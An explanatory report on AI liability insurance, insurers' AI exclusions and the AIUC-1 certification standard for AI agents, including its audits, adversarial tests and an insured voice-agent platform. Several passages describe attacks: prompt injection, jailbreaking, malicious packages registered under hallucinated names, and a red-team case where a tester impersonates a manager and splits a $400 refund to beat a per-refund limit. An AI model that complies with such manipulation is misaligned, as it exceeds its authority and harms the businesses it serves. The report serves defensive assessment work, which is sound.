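# Insurance-backed AI standards, warranties and audits since 2024

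## How AI insurance works and why new policies appeared

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause. Most businesses still rely on ordinary policies for this, and those policies often do not mention AI. But a small group of firms tests AI systems and sells insurance or warranties tied to the results. They include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents (software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, often through other programs); Armilla, which sells AI policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London; and Munich Re, a large reinsurer with a product called aiSure. Some of these arrangements combine a published standard, an audit against it, a certificate and an insurance policy, so a company's test results may affect whether it can buy cover and at what price.

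### From a wrong answer to a claim

A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its own website, as Rosanes recounts in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The loss came to 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The sum is tiny, but liability for a large loss would arise in much the same way.

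Air Canada was the deployer, the company that puts an AI product to use. Often another company, the developer, built the product or the model inside it. A harmed customer will usually start with the deployer, because that is the company the customer dealt with. To win, the customer must show more than that the software was wrong. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body, says a claimant against a provider of generative AI must typically establish that the claimant suffered actual harm, that the provider breached a contract or negligently breached a duty of care, and that this breach caused the harm.

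If the deployer has liability insurance, its insurer pays the legal costs and damages when someone else makes such a claim, up to a maximum called the limit. The deployer pays a premium for this cover. The insurer whose capital pays claims is called the carrier. It may buy protection from a reinsurer, which insures carriers against part of their losses. The deployer may never deal with the carrier directly, because policies are often sold through a managing general agent (MGA), such as Armilla. An MGA designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of carriers and usually does not pay the claims itself. At Lloyd's, a London market in which separate syndicates put up the capital, an approved MGA is called a coverholder.

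Most sizable businesses hold several liability policies. Which one applies depends on how the claimant frames the complaint, not on whether AI was involved, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. A complaint about defective software would likely fall under technology errors and omissions insurance (E&O), which covers mistakes in a company's products and services. A complaint about a biased hiring tool would likely fall under employment practices cover, and one about leaked customer data under cyber insurance. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The same AI system could lead to any of these claims.

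The deployer may also try to recover the loss from the developer, which can reply that the deployer configured the product badly or gave it too much access. Even a deployer that wins this argument may recover little. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap the company's liability at what the customer paid it in the 12 months before the event, and other model developers offer comparable terms. If a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model and an error by that model costs it $2 million in settlements, it can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The deployer must cover the remaining $1.95 million itself unless one of its insurance policies applies. Intellectual property is an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to protect their customers against infringement claims.

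### Warranties, measured triggers and liability policies

Liability insurance is only one of the products on sale. They differ in who gets paid and what that person has to prove.

A performance warranty is a vendor's promise that its AI will meet a stated level of performance. For example, a vendor might promise a hospital that its software will read 95% of suppliers' invoices correctly. If the figure falls to 88% after some months, the hospital shows the vendor the measurement and receives the agreed remedy, perhaps a refund, without having to prove negligence. An insurer may back the warranty by funding the remedy, but the hospital's claim is against the vendor.

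Alternatively, the hospital could hold an insurance policy whose trigger (the event that must happen before the insurer pays) is the measured error rate passing a threshold set in the policy. The insurer then pays for the hospital's own losses. Jia and colleagues describe Munich Re's aiSure as this kind of policy, covering a policyholder's financial losses from AI failures without requiring anyone to bring a legal claim first.

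A liability policy would have paid nothing so far. It would pay if, for example, a supplier sued the hospital over an invoice the software misread. The insurer would then cover the hospital's legal fees and any damages owed to the supplier, up to the policy limit. It would not cover the hospital's own cost of rereading thousands of invoices.

Insurance that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below a threshold can settle a claim faster and with less argument than a lawsuit, provided both sides have agreed in advance how to measure. But it would not pay for one ruinous mistake in 10,000 invoices, because accuracy would still be 99.99%, far above any plausible threshold. Liability insurance suits that case better, if the person harmed can prove fault.

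### Why an insurer would want to test an AI system

To price any of these products, a carrier needs some estimate of the expected loss. In the simplest case, this is the number of uses multiplied by the share that go wrong and by the average cost of each failure. Suppose two deployers each have a chatbot that handles a million conversations a year, and each failure costs $20. The expected yearly loss is $20,000 if the chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations, as the first deployer's does, and $100,000 if it fails in 0.5%, as the second's does.

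Deployers may know whether they are the better or the worse risk, but the carrier generally does not. Economists call this information asymmetry. If half of its customers are of each kind, the carrier must charge everyone about $60,000 to break even, before its own costs. That is three times what the better deployers expect to lose, so many of them will go without cover. The carrier is left with the worse ones and has to raise the premium towards $100,000. This is adverse selection, in which those with the worst risks are the keenest to buy insurance. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in the 1970s, and it predicts that cover will shrink or vanish where sellers cannot check what buyers know. A test that separates the two chatbots would let the carrier charge each deployer something close to its own expected loss.

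Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, so it arises after the sale. A deployer that used to pay staff to check its chatbot's answers might stop once it has a policy. A single test before the sale does little to prevent this, because the carrier needs to know what the policyholder does for the rest of the year. Jia and colleagues suggest that carriers write continuing duties into their policies, such as model audits, third-party certification, reporting, and restrictions on use. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds lower premiums for safer practice and the refusal of claims from policyholders who broke the terms. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, though he did the underlying research before joining.

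A mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, provides some direct evidence that insurers know little about their clients' use of AI. The association asked its members for their opinions on AI losses and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer. The association wrote that insurers are "remote" from their clients' use of AI, collect little data on it when they sell a policy, and have few past claims to go by. Yet only 18% of responses rated clients' management of AI risk as inadequate.

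There is some reason to doubt that confidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report from AIUC, contrasts it with a survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and questions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the underwriters had no data to support their more optimistic view. The Lloyd's results also rest on few responses. The association drew up 65 loss scenarios but received enough responses to analyse only four, with no more than 19 responses for any of them. Wrong advice from a professional firm that relied on AI was the most worrying of the four, scoring 10.72 out of 25 for overall impact. The association called the general level of concern modest and expected the exposure to grow.

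Testing can partly make up for the missing claims data. Trout points out that when commercial nuclear power was new, insurers could not cheaply try to break a reactor, whereas anyone with access to a live AI system can attack it on purpose and count the failures, a practice known as red-teaming. This supplies only the failure rate, one of the three numbers in the sum above. It doesn't measure what a failure costs, and real users may provoke failures more or less often than testers do. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, notes that AI agents' behaviour can vary between runs and that they leave little record of what they did and why. This makes the risk hard to price and presumably also makes claims hard to settle.

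### Silent cover and the exclusions of 2026

Separate AI policies appeared largely because ordinary policies were ambiguous about AI, and carriers then began to resolve that ambiguity against their customers. Testing did not itself require a separate policy, since a carrier could in principle test a client's chatbot before renewing an ordinary one.

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies without AI in mind. Where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name, any cover it gives for them is called silent cover. The policyholder may assume that such losses are covered, while the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced, or may contest the claim. The term comes from "silent cyber", the same problem with computer attacks a decade ago, which ended with Lloyd's requiring every policy to state whether it covered them. Affirmative cover, by contrast, is insurance whose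 wording explicitly covers AI losses. A cyber policy is a poor substitute for it, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow explains, because it mainly covers data breaches and network failures, not biased decisions or bad advice.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, meaning that it sits inside conventional policies never designed for it, chiefly cyber, general liability, technology E&O, and directors' and officers' policies. This figure is from Rosanes's account of a report by AIUC, which researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote. AIUC sells certification and insurance for AI agents, so it gains if carriers and their customers believe the figure, a criticism that its report acknowledges. The figure's precision is also limited because carriers hardly record their clients' use of AI, as the Lloyd's survey found. The general claim still seems sound, since affirmative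 cover is new and rare, and nearly all other exposure must be either silent or excluded.

Insurers have been excluding a growing share of AI risk. An exclusion is policy wording that removes a type of loss from cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American carriers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) that carriers can add to general liability policies. The broadest, as Fenwick describes it, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The other two remove narrower parts of the same cover. Roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO's forms, according to an estimate that PYMNTS repeats in *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so an optional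 ISO form can spread fast.

Some carriers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it. Because the wording covers alleged use, CSIS reads it as allowing the carrier to invoke the exclusion whenever a claimant asserts that AI was involved, however weakly. PYMNTS reports that Berkley has introduced such absolute exclusions for directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary policies, and that courts have not yet settled how broadly they apply.

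The ISO and Berkley exclusions would affect different claims. A passenger who overpays because of a chatbot's bad advice has suffered no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have covered the claim even without the ISO exclusions. An E&O policy might well have covered it, but Berkley's wording would remove that cover. By contrast, the broadest ISO form would remove cover for defamation, which falls under personal and advertising injury in a general liability policy. For example, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements about its business in Google's AI search summaries.

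American carriers generally file AI exclusions with state insurance regulators, which have mostly approved them. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of carriers' requests to exclude AI damages. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and according to PYMNTS, Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many policies contain an exclusion, because approval allows a carrier to use one but doesn't require it to. AIG, another large insurer with a filing, has said that it has no current plans to use its own. The share of American businesses that have lost cover will remain unclear until more policies have come up for renewal.

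Carriers have reason to want the option, because US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. CSIS takes that figure from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. The starting number was presumably small, but the count rose by 137% in the final year alone.

### What buyers want and what insurers can bear

The best evidence of demand for AI insurance predates the exclusions. In February 2025 the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, polled 600 people with a say in their company's insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. The Association calls this willingness "surprisingly high" and advises caution, which seems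 right because respondents were not committing to buy anything. The sample also included only companies that already used generative AI and had bought insurance in the past three years, so the 90% figure applies to likely customers rather than to businesses in general.

In the same survey, over 60% of firms with more than 50 employees believed that their existing insurance covered these risks. Some were no doubt right, but many must have been counting on silent cover, which carriers began to withdraw less than a year later.

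Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a severe failure with it, were the most interested in insurance. Jia and colleagues see this as a hint of adverse selection. The evidence is limited because an insurer can ask about usage and past failures and set the premium accordingly. Adverse selection becomes a problem when insurers can't discover a risk by asking.

In the same study, Jia and colleagues assessed the supply side using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and the information asymmetry between insurer and insured. Two concern the market: whether premiums can be adequate and coverage limits acceptable. The last two are whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and whether the law permits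 it. Generative AI did worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. On all three, Jia and colleagues gave it their lowest grade, which is for risks that violate the conditions of traditional insurance. They were more hopeful about frequency and expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from. They call the grading subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion.

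The maximum loss is a problem because many policyholders use the same few models, so a single fault could produce many claims at once. The average loss is a problem because there are hardly any past losses to average. CSIS illustrates the spread with four cases: Air Canada's 812 dollars, $25 million that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup with faked video of its executives, the $110 million claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The cases are not all the same kind of failure, although the paper presents each as a system confidently generating false content. Criminals used AI to deceive Arup's staff, and Anthropic's case was about copyright. The Google figure is also the amount claimed, not an amount paid. The losses might vary less if they were sorted by type, but each type would have even fewer cases, so an actuary would be no better off.

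Customers wanted cover that ordinary policies were starting to exclude, but carriers could not yet price the risk with confidence. The standalone policies now on sale are cautious. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. Low limits reduce insurers' exposure to an enormous loss, and tests or audits before the sale help address information asymmetry. Insurers will have to wait for claims to learn the average loss.

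## What AIUC-1 requires and how it tests an agent

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in July 2025. To get an agent certified, a vendor gives an outside auditor access to its records, and AIUC tests the agent with adversarial prompts to see how it fails. The certificate lasts 12 months and can qualify the vendor for insurance that AIUC sells. KPMG, the accounting firm, holds a certificate for one of its own agents and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders.

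Many corporate customers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the vendor's controls over its information systems. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* (2026) that SOC 2 does not cover the risks peculiar to agents. One such risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the whole inbox. Another certificate, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages its AI rather than how any one agent behaves. KPMG obtained ISO 42001 certification in November 2025, CFO Dive reports, and later obtained AIUC-1 for a single product, aIQ Capture.

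### Six domains and 51 requirements

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 contains 51 requirements in six domains. Each requirement has a code, a short statement of its aim, and a list of controls, the practical measures that would meet it. The full release appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

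The eight data and privacy requirements cover what data the agent can access and what it might leak. A003 requires a vendor to limit the agent's access to data according to its task and the user's role. A005 requires the vendor to keep one customer's data from reaching another customer, so that an agent serving two rival retailers cannot quote one's sales figures to the other.

The ten security requirements deal mainly with attackers. B001 calls for outside testers to attack the agent at least once a quarter, using methods such as prompt injection and jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its restrictions). B006 requires technical limits on what the agent can access, such as a list of approved services, and alerts when it tries to exceed them.

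Safety has 12 requirements, most of which concern what the agent says or writes. C003 requires safeguards against harmful outputs, which AIUC says include angry replies, offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice. C004 requires the vendor to keep the agent on topic, so that a shop's chatbot does not give medical advice, for example. C001 requires the vendor to write a risk taxonomy, a list of the harms its agent could cause, graded by severity. One of the outside tests (C012) takes its targets from that list, so a harm the vendor leaves off may go untested.

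The four reliability requirements cover hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and unsafe tool calls. A tool call is an agent's instruction to use an outside function, such as a payment system or a database. Tool calls matter to an insurer because an agent can use them to spend money or delete records.

Accountability is the largest domain, with 15 requirements, mostly for plans and records. The vendor must prepare for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly hallucinations, name who approves changes to the system, keep logs, and tell users that they are dealing with AI. Li, the Amerisure actuary, worries that agents leave little record of what they did. E015 partly addresses this by requiring the vendor to record inputs, processing steps and outputs. Capturing the agent's full chain of actions and making the logs tamper-evident are optional, though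 an insurer disputing a claim would want both.

The society domain has only two requirements, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Domain | Requirements | Outside tests at least every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | None |
| Security | 10 | Attacks such as prompt injection (B001) |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful outputs (C010), out-of-scope outputs (C011), risks from the vendor's own taxonomy (C012) |
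| Reliability | 4 | Hallucinations (D002), tool calls (D004) |
| Accountability | 15 | None |
| Society | 2 | None |

Six of the 51 requirements require the vendor to let outsiders test the running agent. For the rest, an auditor relies on documents, settings, code and logs. The outside tests cover more than those six requirements, because they also check safeguards that other requirements call for. For example, D003 requires limits on tool calls, and the tests under D004 check whether those limits hold. No comparable test covers the failure plans, which a vendor could write well and never rehearse.

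### What a vendor can leave out

AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into core ones, which a vendor "should" have in place, and supplemental ones, which it "may". Some whole requirements are optional too. AIUC's submission describes five of them that way:

- flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007)
- monitoring the agent across risk categories (C008)
- letting users give feedback and intervene in real time (C009)
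- running a quality management system (E013)
- keeping documentation on how the system works (E017)

The security domain may contain others. Before the July release, Aguardic, a software vendor, described that domain's requirements as a mix of mandatory and optional. It listed every data and privacy requirement as mandatory.

Most of AIUC-1's provisions on human oversight are optional. When AIUC matched its standard to the practices that the Financial Stability Board was proposing for banks, it listed C007, C009, human approval of sensitive actions, and some review and record-keeping under human oversight. Each of these appears to be either an optional requirement or a supplemental control. A vendor could therefore obtain a certificate for an agent whose actions no person approves and whose users have no stop button. The mandatory failure plans must include immediate steps to limit damage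 (AIUC's example is the ability to freeze the system), but those steps come after something has gone wrong.

Leaving human approval optional may make sense. A voice agent that handles thousands of calls is little use if a person must confirm each step, and a spending limit may protect almost as well at less cost. Even so, AIUC recommended more to the Board than it requires of its own customers. It proposed that a bank's staff be able to pause or constrain an agent, and that the bank test whether this works.

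Some requirements can also be left out because they do not apply to the agent. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide from the certified voice AI company ElevenLabs, says the controls depend on each agent's capabilities. A voice agent that writes no code would presumably not need to meet AIUC's rules on secure code.

### From scoping to certificate

Certification starts with scoping. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and the assessment depends on what that agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it will run. Vendors usually begin with their highest-risk agents, according to an article by an author at the auditing firm Schellman, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIUC's team then checks the agent against the requirements and helps the vendor close any gaps.

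An auditor gathers the evidence, and the vendor chooses that auditor from the few firms AIUC has accredited so far. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited firm in February, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. According to Sensiba, the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs as well as written policies. For example, if a vendor's policy allows only two engineers to change the agent's instructions, the auditor could check the access settings to see who actually can.

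AIUC runs the technical tests, which check for hallucinations, prompt injection, unsafe tool use and data leakage. Before the final audit, the vendor fixes the weaknesses found in these tests. The standard calls for vendors to appoint "expert third parties" for its quarterly tests and to keep records of those experts' independence. AIUC currently acts as that third party, although it also wrote the standard and sells the insurance.

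The auditor then collects the evidence, checks it against the requirements and writes the audit report. The report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, as Sensiba explains. Announcements can confuse these roles. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for auditors, wrote that Schellman had conducted the certification of its agents. Under AIUC's procedure, Schellman would have audited the controls, while AIUC tested the agents and decided whether to certify them.

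The process takes four to eight weeks according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and roughly four to ten according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a summary by Fin, a certified customer service vendor. The lower figures apply to companies that already govern their AI well. Fin says the certificate remains valid for 12 months only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. After a year, the vendor needs a new audit.

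### How many tests, and what counts as a pass

Accounts of the amount of testing vary. Sensiba describes thousands of adversarial prompts and ElevenLabs thousands of simulations, while KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests of aIQ Capture in areas including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Some variation is reasonable, since an agent with more tools has more ways to fail. But the July text sets no minimum number of scenarios, so a certificate alone doesn't show how thoroughly an agent was tested.

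The July text contains no pass mark either. Testers grade their findings by severity, and KPMG said they had found no critical or major vulnerabilities in its product. That does not rule out minor vulnerabilities, or more serious ones in the first round, since a vendor can repair faults before certification. C001 lets each vendor set severity grades to suit its own tolerance for risk. If testers use those grades, the same fault could count as major at one company and minor at another.

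AIUC may apply a threshold internally, but a buyer or carrier who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether an agent failed 1 or 20 out of 1,000 tests.

Suppose a carrier did see the full results, and they showed no serious failures in 900 tests. If the tests were a random sample of ordinary use, an agent with a true failure rate of *p* would get through all 900 with probability (1 − *p*)^900, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.33%. So the carrier could be 95% confident only that the agent fails seriously in fewer than about 0.33% of conversations. Over a million conversations a year, a 0.33% rate would mean about 3,300 serious failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 tests without a serious failure.

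The real tests are not a random sample of ordinary use, so the failure rate in practice may be higher or lower. Many scenarios are probably also variants of one another, so 900 tests would provide less information than 900 independent ones. AIUC-1 results therefore seem more useful for comparing agents that have gone through similar tests, or for finding faults to repair, than for calculating a premium directly.

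### An agent that attempts an unauthorised refund

AIUC's submission illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The agent should be able to use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits for its identity and task. AIUC gives no figures, but an online shop's agent might, for example, be allowed to refund up to $100 at a time.

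D003.1 covers the authorisation and validation of tool calls. The shop's agent can call the order database and the refund tool, but not the tool that pays suppliers. Before a refund goes through, ordinary software checks that the order exists and belongs to this customer, and that the amount does not exceed the price paid. These checks work best outside the model, because a customer who talks the model into a fraudulent refund still has to get past them.

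D003.2 covers rate or transaction limits. If the shop allows refunds of up to $100 each and 20 refunds an hour, a failing agent can lose at most $2,000 an hour through this tool. This should interest an insurer because it limits the cost of a failure, which red-teaming does not measure.

D003.3 requires records of the agent's tool calls. The shop can use them to see that the agent refunded $90 on a given order at 14:05, and an insurer can check a claim against them.

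AIUC treats D003.4, human approval for sensitive actions, as supplemental. The shop might have an employee confirm every refund above $50, or it might not require approval.

An auditor can confirm from settings and logs that these measures exist. Test D004.1 is meant to show whether they work, by having an outside tester try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. Suppose the tester poses as a store manager and demands a $400 refund on a $400 order. The model agrees, but the $100 limit blocks the payment. The tester then asks for four refunds of $100 each. All four go through because each is within the limit and there is no cap on the total refunded per order.

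The tester records this as a finding and grades its severity. The vendor adds a limit per order, and the tester repeats the attack, ideally with a few variations, to see whether the fix works. In AIUC's illustration, the final report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the fix, the retest, the remaining risk, and any conditions on approval. AIUC states explicitly that the institution using the agent, not the assessor or the tool's provider, then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

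Some wrong refunds would still get through. If the agent misreads the returns policy and refunds $80 to a customer who missed the deadline, it has used an approved tool within its limits, so the core controls in D003 will not stop it. The hallucination test (D002) might catch the fault if a tester asked about deadlines. At 2,000 such refunds a year, the shop would lose $160,000, though no single transaction would look odd.

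### Quarterly revisions and the rules for coding agents

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from the security testing company Mindgard. AIUC also merged two accountability requirements into others in the first quarter, so the codes E007 and E014 are now unused.

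The July release has two more requirements than the version of the standard that Aguardic described earlier, one in data and privacy and one in security. They appear to be A008 and B010, which have the last codes in their domains and mostly concern agents that write software.

A008 deals with credentials, the passwords and keys that let one program use another. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to connect a website to a payment service and pastes the secret key into the chat. The agent might write the key into the website's code, where anyone who obtained the code could use the key to take payments. A008 requires the vendor to have safeguards that detect credentials in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and store them securely when the agent needs them.

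B010 covers flaws in the code itself. One of its core controls promotes ways of writing database queries that prevent the database from running commands an attacker types into a web form. Another covers packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. AIUC suggests checking that a package exists before including it, which helps only until the attacker has registered the name.

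These additions matter because Cursor and Lovable, which are both certified, sell coding tools, and a flaw in generated code can spread to every product built with it. But B010 has no quarterly outside test of its own. Testers would examine the security of generated code only if the vendor had listed it in its risk taxonomy or if it came up in their attacks under B001. Otherwise, the auditor would have to rely on evidence that the safeguards exist.

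Quarterly revisions keep the standard close to current attacks but make certificates harder to compare, since two from the same year may rest on different requirements. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that an assessment record could identify the version of the criteria used. Buyers would benefit from asking for the version when a vendor presents an AIUC-1 certificate.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

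On 19 October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint assurance certification with AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

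The combination makes sense because an agent's safeguards are only as secure as the company that runs them. In the refund example, a tester might find that no customer can persuade the agent to exceed its $100 limit, but a former employee whose password still works might be able to raise that limit to $10,000. AIUC-1 partly addresses this in B007, which requires vendors to restrict who can change the agent's configuration and to review access every quarter. SOC 2 covers controls across the vendor's information systems more generally. Customers could in principle get one consistent account instead of two reports that may differ in date and in the systems they cover.

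The AICPA has proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). If the joint offering launches on schedule, the new criteria may well not be final yet, so vendors in the pilot could face a second round of changes soon afterwards.

The partnership with the AICPA may also strengthen AIUC-1's standing by involving an established outside body. In May 2026 Zeltser objected that AIUC accredits its own auditors, and that AIUC-1 is therefore a "standard" on the company's own authority. The partnership does not by itself change who accredits the auditors or runs the tests.

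### Scope, documents and changes of model

Zeltser also objected that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which to certify. The July requirements and controls still contain no definition, although AIUC proposed one to the Financial Stability Board, describing an agent as software that pursues a goal it is given and chooses and carries out actions with some autonomy. Adding this definition to the standard would make it harder to certify a simple chatbot as an agent, but a company with ten agents could still choose to certify the least risky one.

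Headlines make the problem worse because they tend to name the company. In November 2026, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A customer would still need to know which agents the audit covered. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows, and to treat a vague description of scope as a sign that the certificate won't cover what they use.

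Even a precise scope may not match the customer's setup. The online shop might buy a certified refund agent, raise its limit from $100 to $5,000 and connect it to a second database. AIUC acknowledged to the Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has properly configured and controlled its own use of the AI. A vendor can document which security duties are its own and which are the customer's, but this is a supplemental control under E017, an optional requirement.

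Zeltser wrote that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. This remains true only of the society domain. Its two requirements let a vendor "implement or document" guardrails, and the core control for each is test results from the underlying model's developer. A vendor could therefore meet both without testing its own agent.

The safety domain is more mixed. A vendor can meet C001 with a written taxonomy and C002 with records of its own tests and approvals, but C010, C011 and C012 require outside testing every quarter. Mindgard says that documents alone cannot satisfy the testing requirements in security, safety and reliability. This is compatible with Zeltser's point because the safety domain contains both kinds of requirement. His advice to ask what testing took place in the safety and society domains is still good, particularly for society.

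The underlying model can also change after the tests. Most vendors build their agents on another company's model, and a new version may respond differently to the same attack. AIUC-1 does cover changes the vendor makes deliberately. Under E004, the vendor must define which changes need approval, including the choice of model, major edits to the agent's instructions, and anything that materially shifts the agent's performance. AIUC suggests a threshold of 10% in either direction for such shifts. Under C002, the vendor must then run its own tests on the changed system before deploying it.

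Outside testing instead follows a fixed schedule. If AIUC tests an agent on 1 June and the vendor switches models on 3 June, the new version could run for almost three months before an outsider examines it. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a change of model, model version or safety settings should prompt a reassessment of whatever the change affected. The July requirements of AIUC-1 don't include this trigger for outside tests.

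A developer might also change a model without the vendor's knowledge, and then nobody at the vendor would start the approval process. E006 requires vendors to investigate their model suppliers, but AIUC's examples of what to check, such as data handling, security and compliance, do not include whether the supplier gives notice of changes. Vendors that monitor their agents' outputs might notice a shift in behaviour, although ongoing monitoring across risk categories (C008) is optional.

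Zeltser also warned that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and told buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. According to Fin, however, a vendor that skips the quarterly tests loses its certificate, so one that is still valid in month 11 should mean that AIUC has tested the agent within the past three months. The certificate doesn't show what those tests found or which version of the model AIUC tested.

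## How an AIUC-1 certificate led to insurance for ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it had become the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers the voice agents that other businesses build on its ElevenAgents platform to answer customers' calls, make sales and schedule appointments. It seems to be the first publicised policy tied to AIUC-1. Some reports wrongly called it the world's first AI insurance policy, but Jia and colleagues had already described Munich Re's aiSure in 2025.

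The policy is not public. ElevenLabs has said how many tests its agents went through and given an example of a loss that insurance can now cover. It has not disclosed the limit, the premium, the deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears), the exclusions, the exact trigger, or the names of the carriers.

### 5,835 tests and three million agents

ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC bases its scenarios on documented AI failures, including hallucinations and prompt injection. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it did not list the 14 categories or say how many tests the agents failed.

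If AIUC spread its 5,835 tests evenly, each category had about 417. If the agents passed all 417 in one category, a carrier could be 95% confident that the failure rate in that category was below about 0.7%, by the same reasoning as for KPMG's 900 tests. If they passed all 5,835, the carrier could be 95% confident that the overall failure rate was below about 0.05%. Both estimates assume that the tests resemble a random sample of real calls, which they don't.

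It is also unclear which agents AIUC tested. ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform, so there was less than one test for every 500 agents. The testers must have used a sample or standard configurations. But much of an agent's behaviour depends on how the customer sets it up. A dentist's agent that only books appointments can do less damage than a lender's agent that quotes interest rates.

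ElevenLabs seems to accept this point for certification. It says agents built on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to a certificate of their own, so its customers have to do the rest. One customer, which had built an agent to answer questions about property, took four weeks. The insurance might work differently and cover agents that have no certificate of their own. If so, the carriers are relying on tests of the platform to judge millions of agents that nobody tested individually.

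Safeguards that operate after the sale may give the carriers some help. ElevenLabs says it can automatically end unsafe conversations and that it runs automated checks on all calls to track safety over time. A carrier could use these records to see whether an agent is becoming less safe. It is not public whether the policy requires ElevenLabs to keep the checks running or share the results.

### Who could make a claim

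TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes ElevenLabs as the policyholder. The summary gets some names wrong, so its details deserve some caution. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The two accounts are compatible, but neither makes clear whether the customers are also insured.

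Reports of AIUC's own plans also differ on whom its policies would cover. When AIUC launched in July 2025, Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* described cover for AI companies, which would use it to protect their business customers. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, wrote that the policies would cover both vendors and customers.

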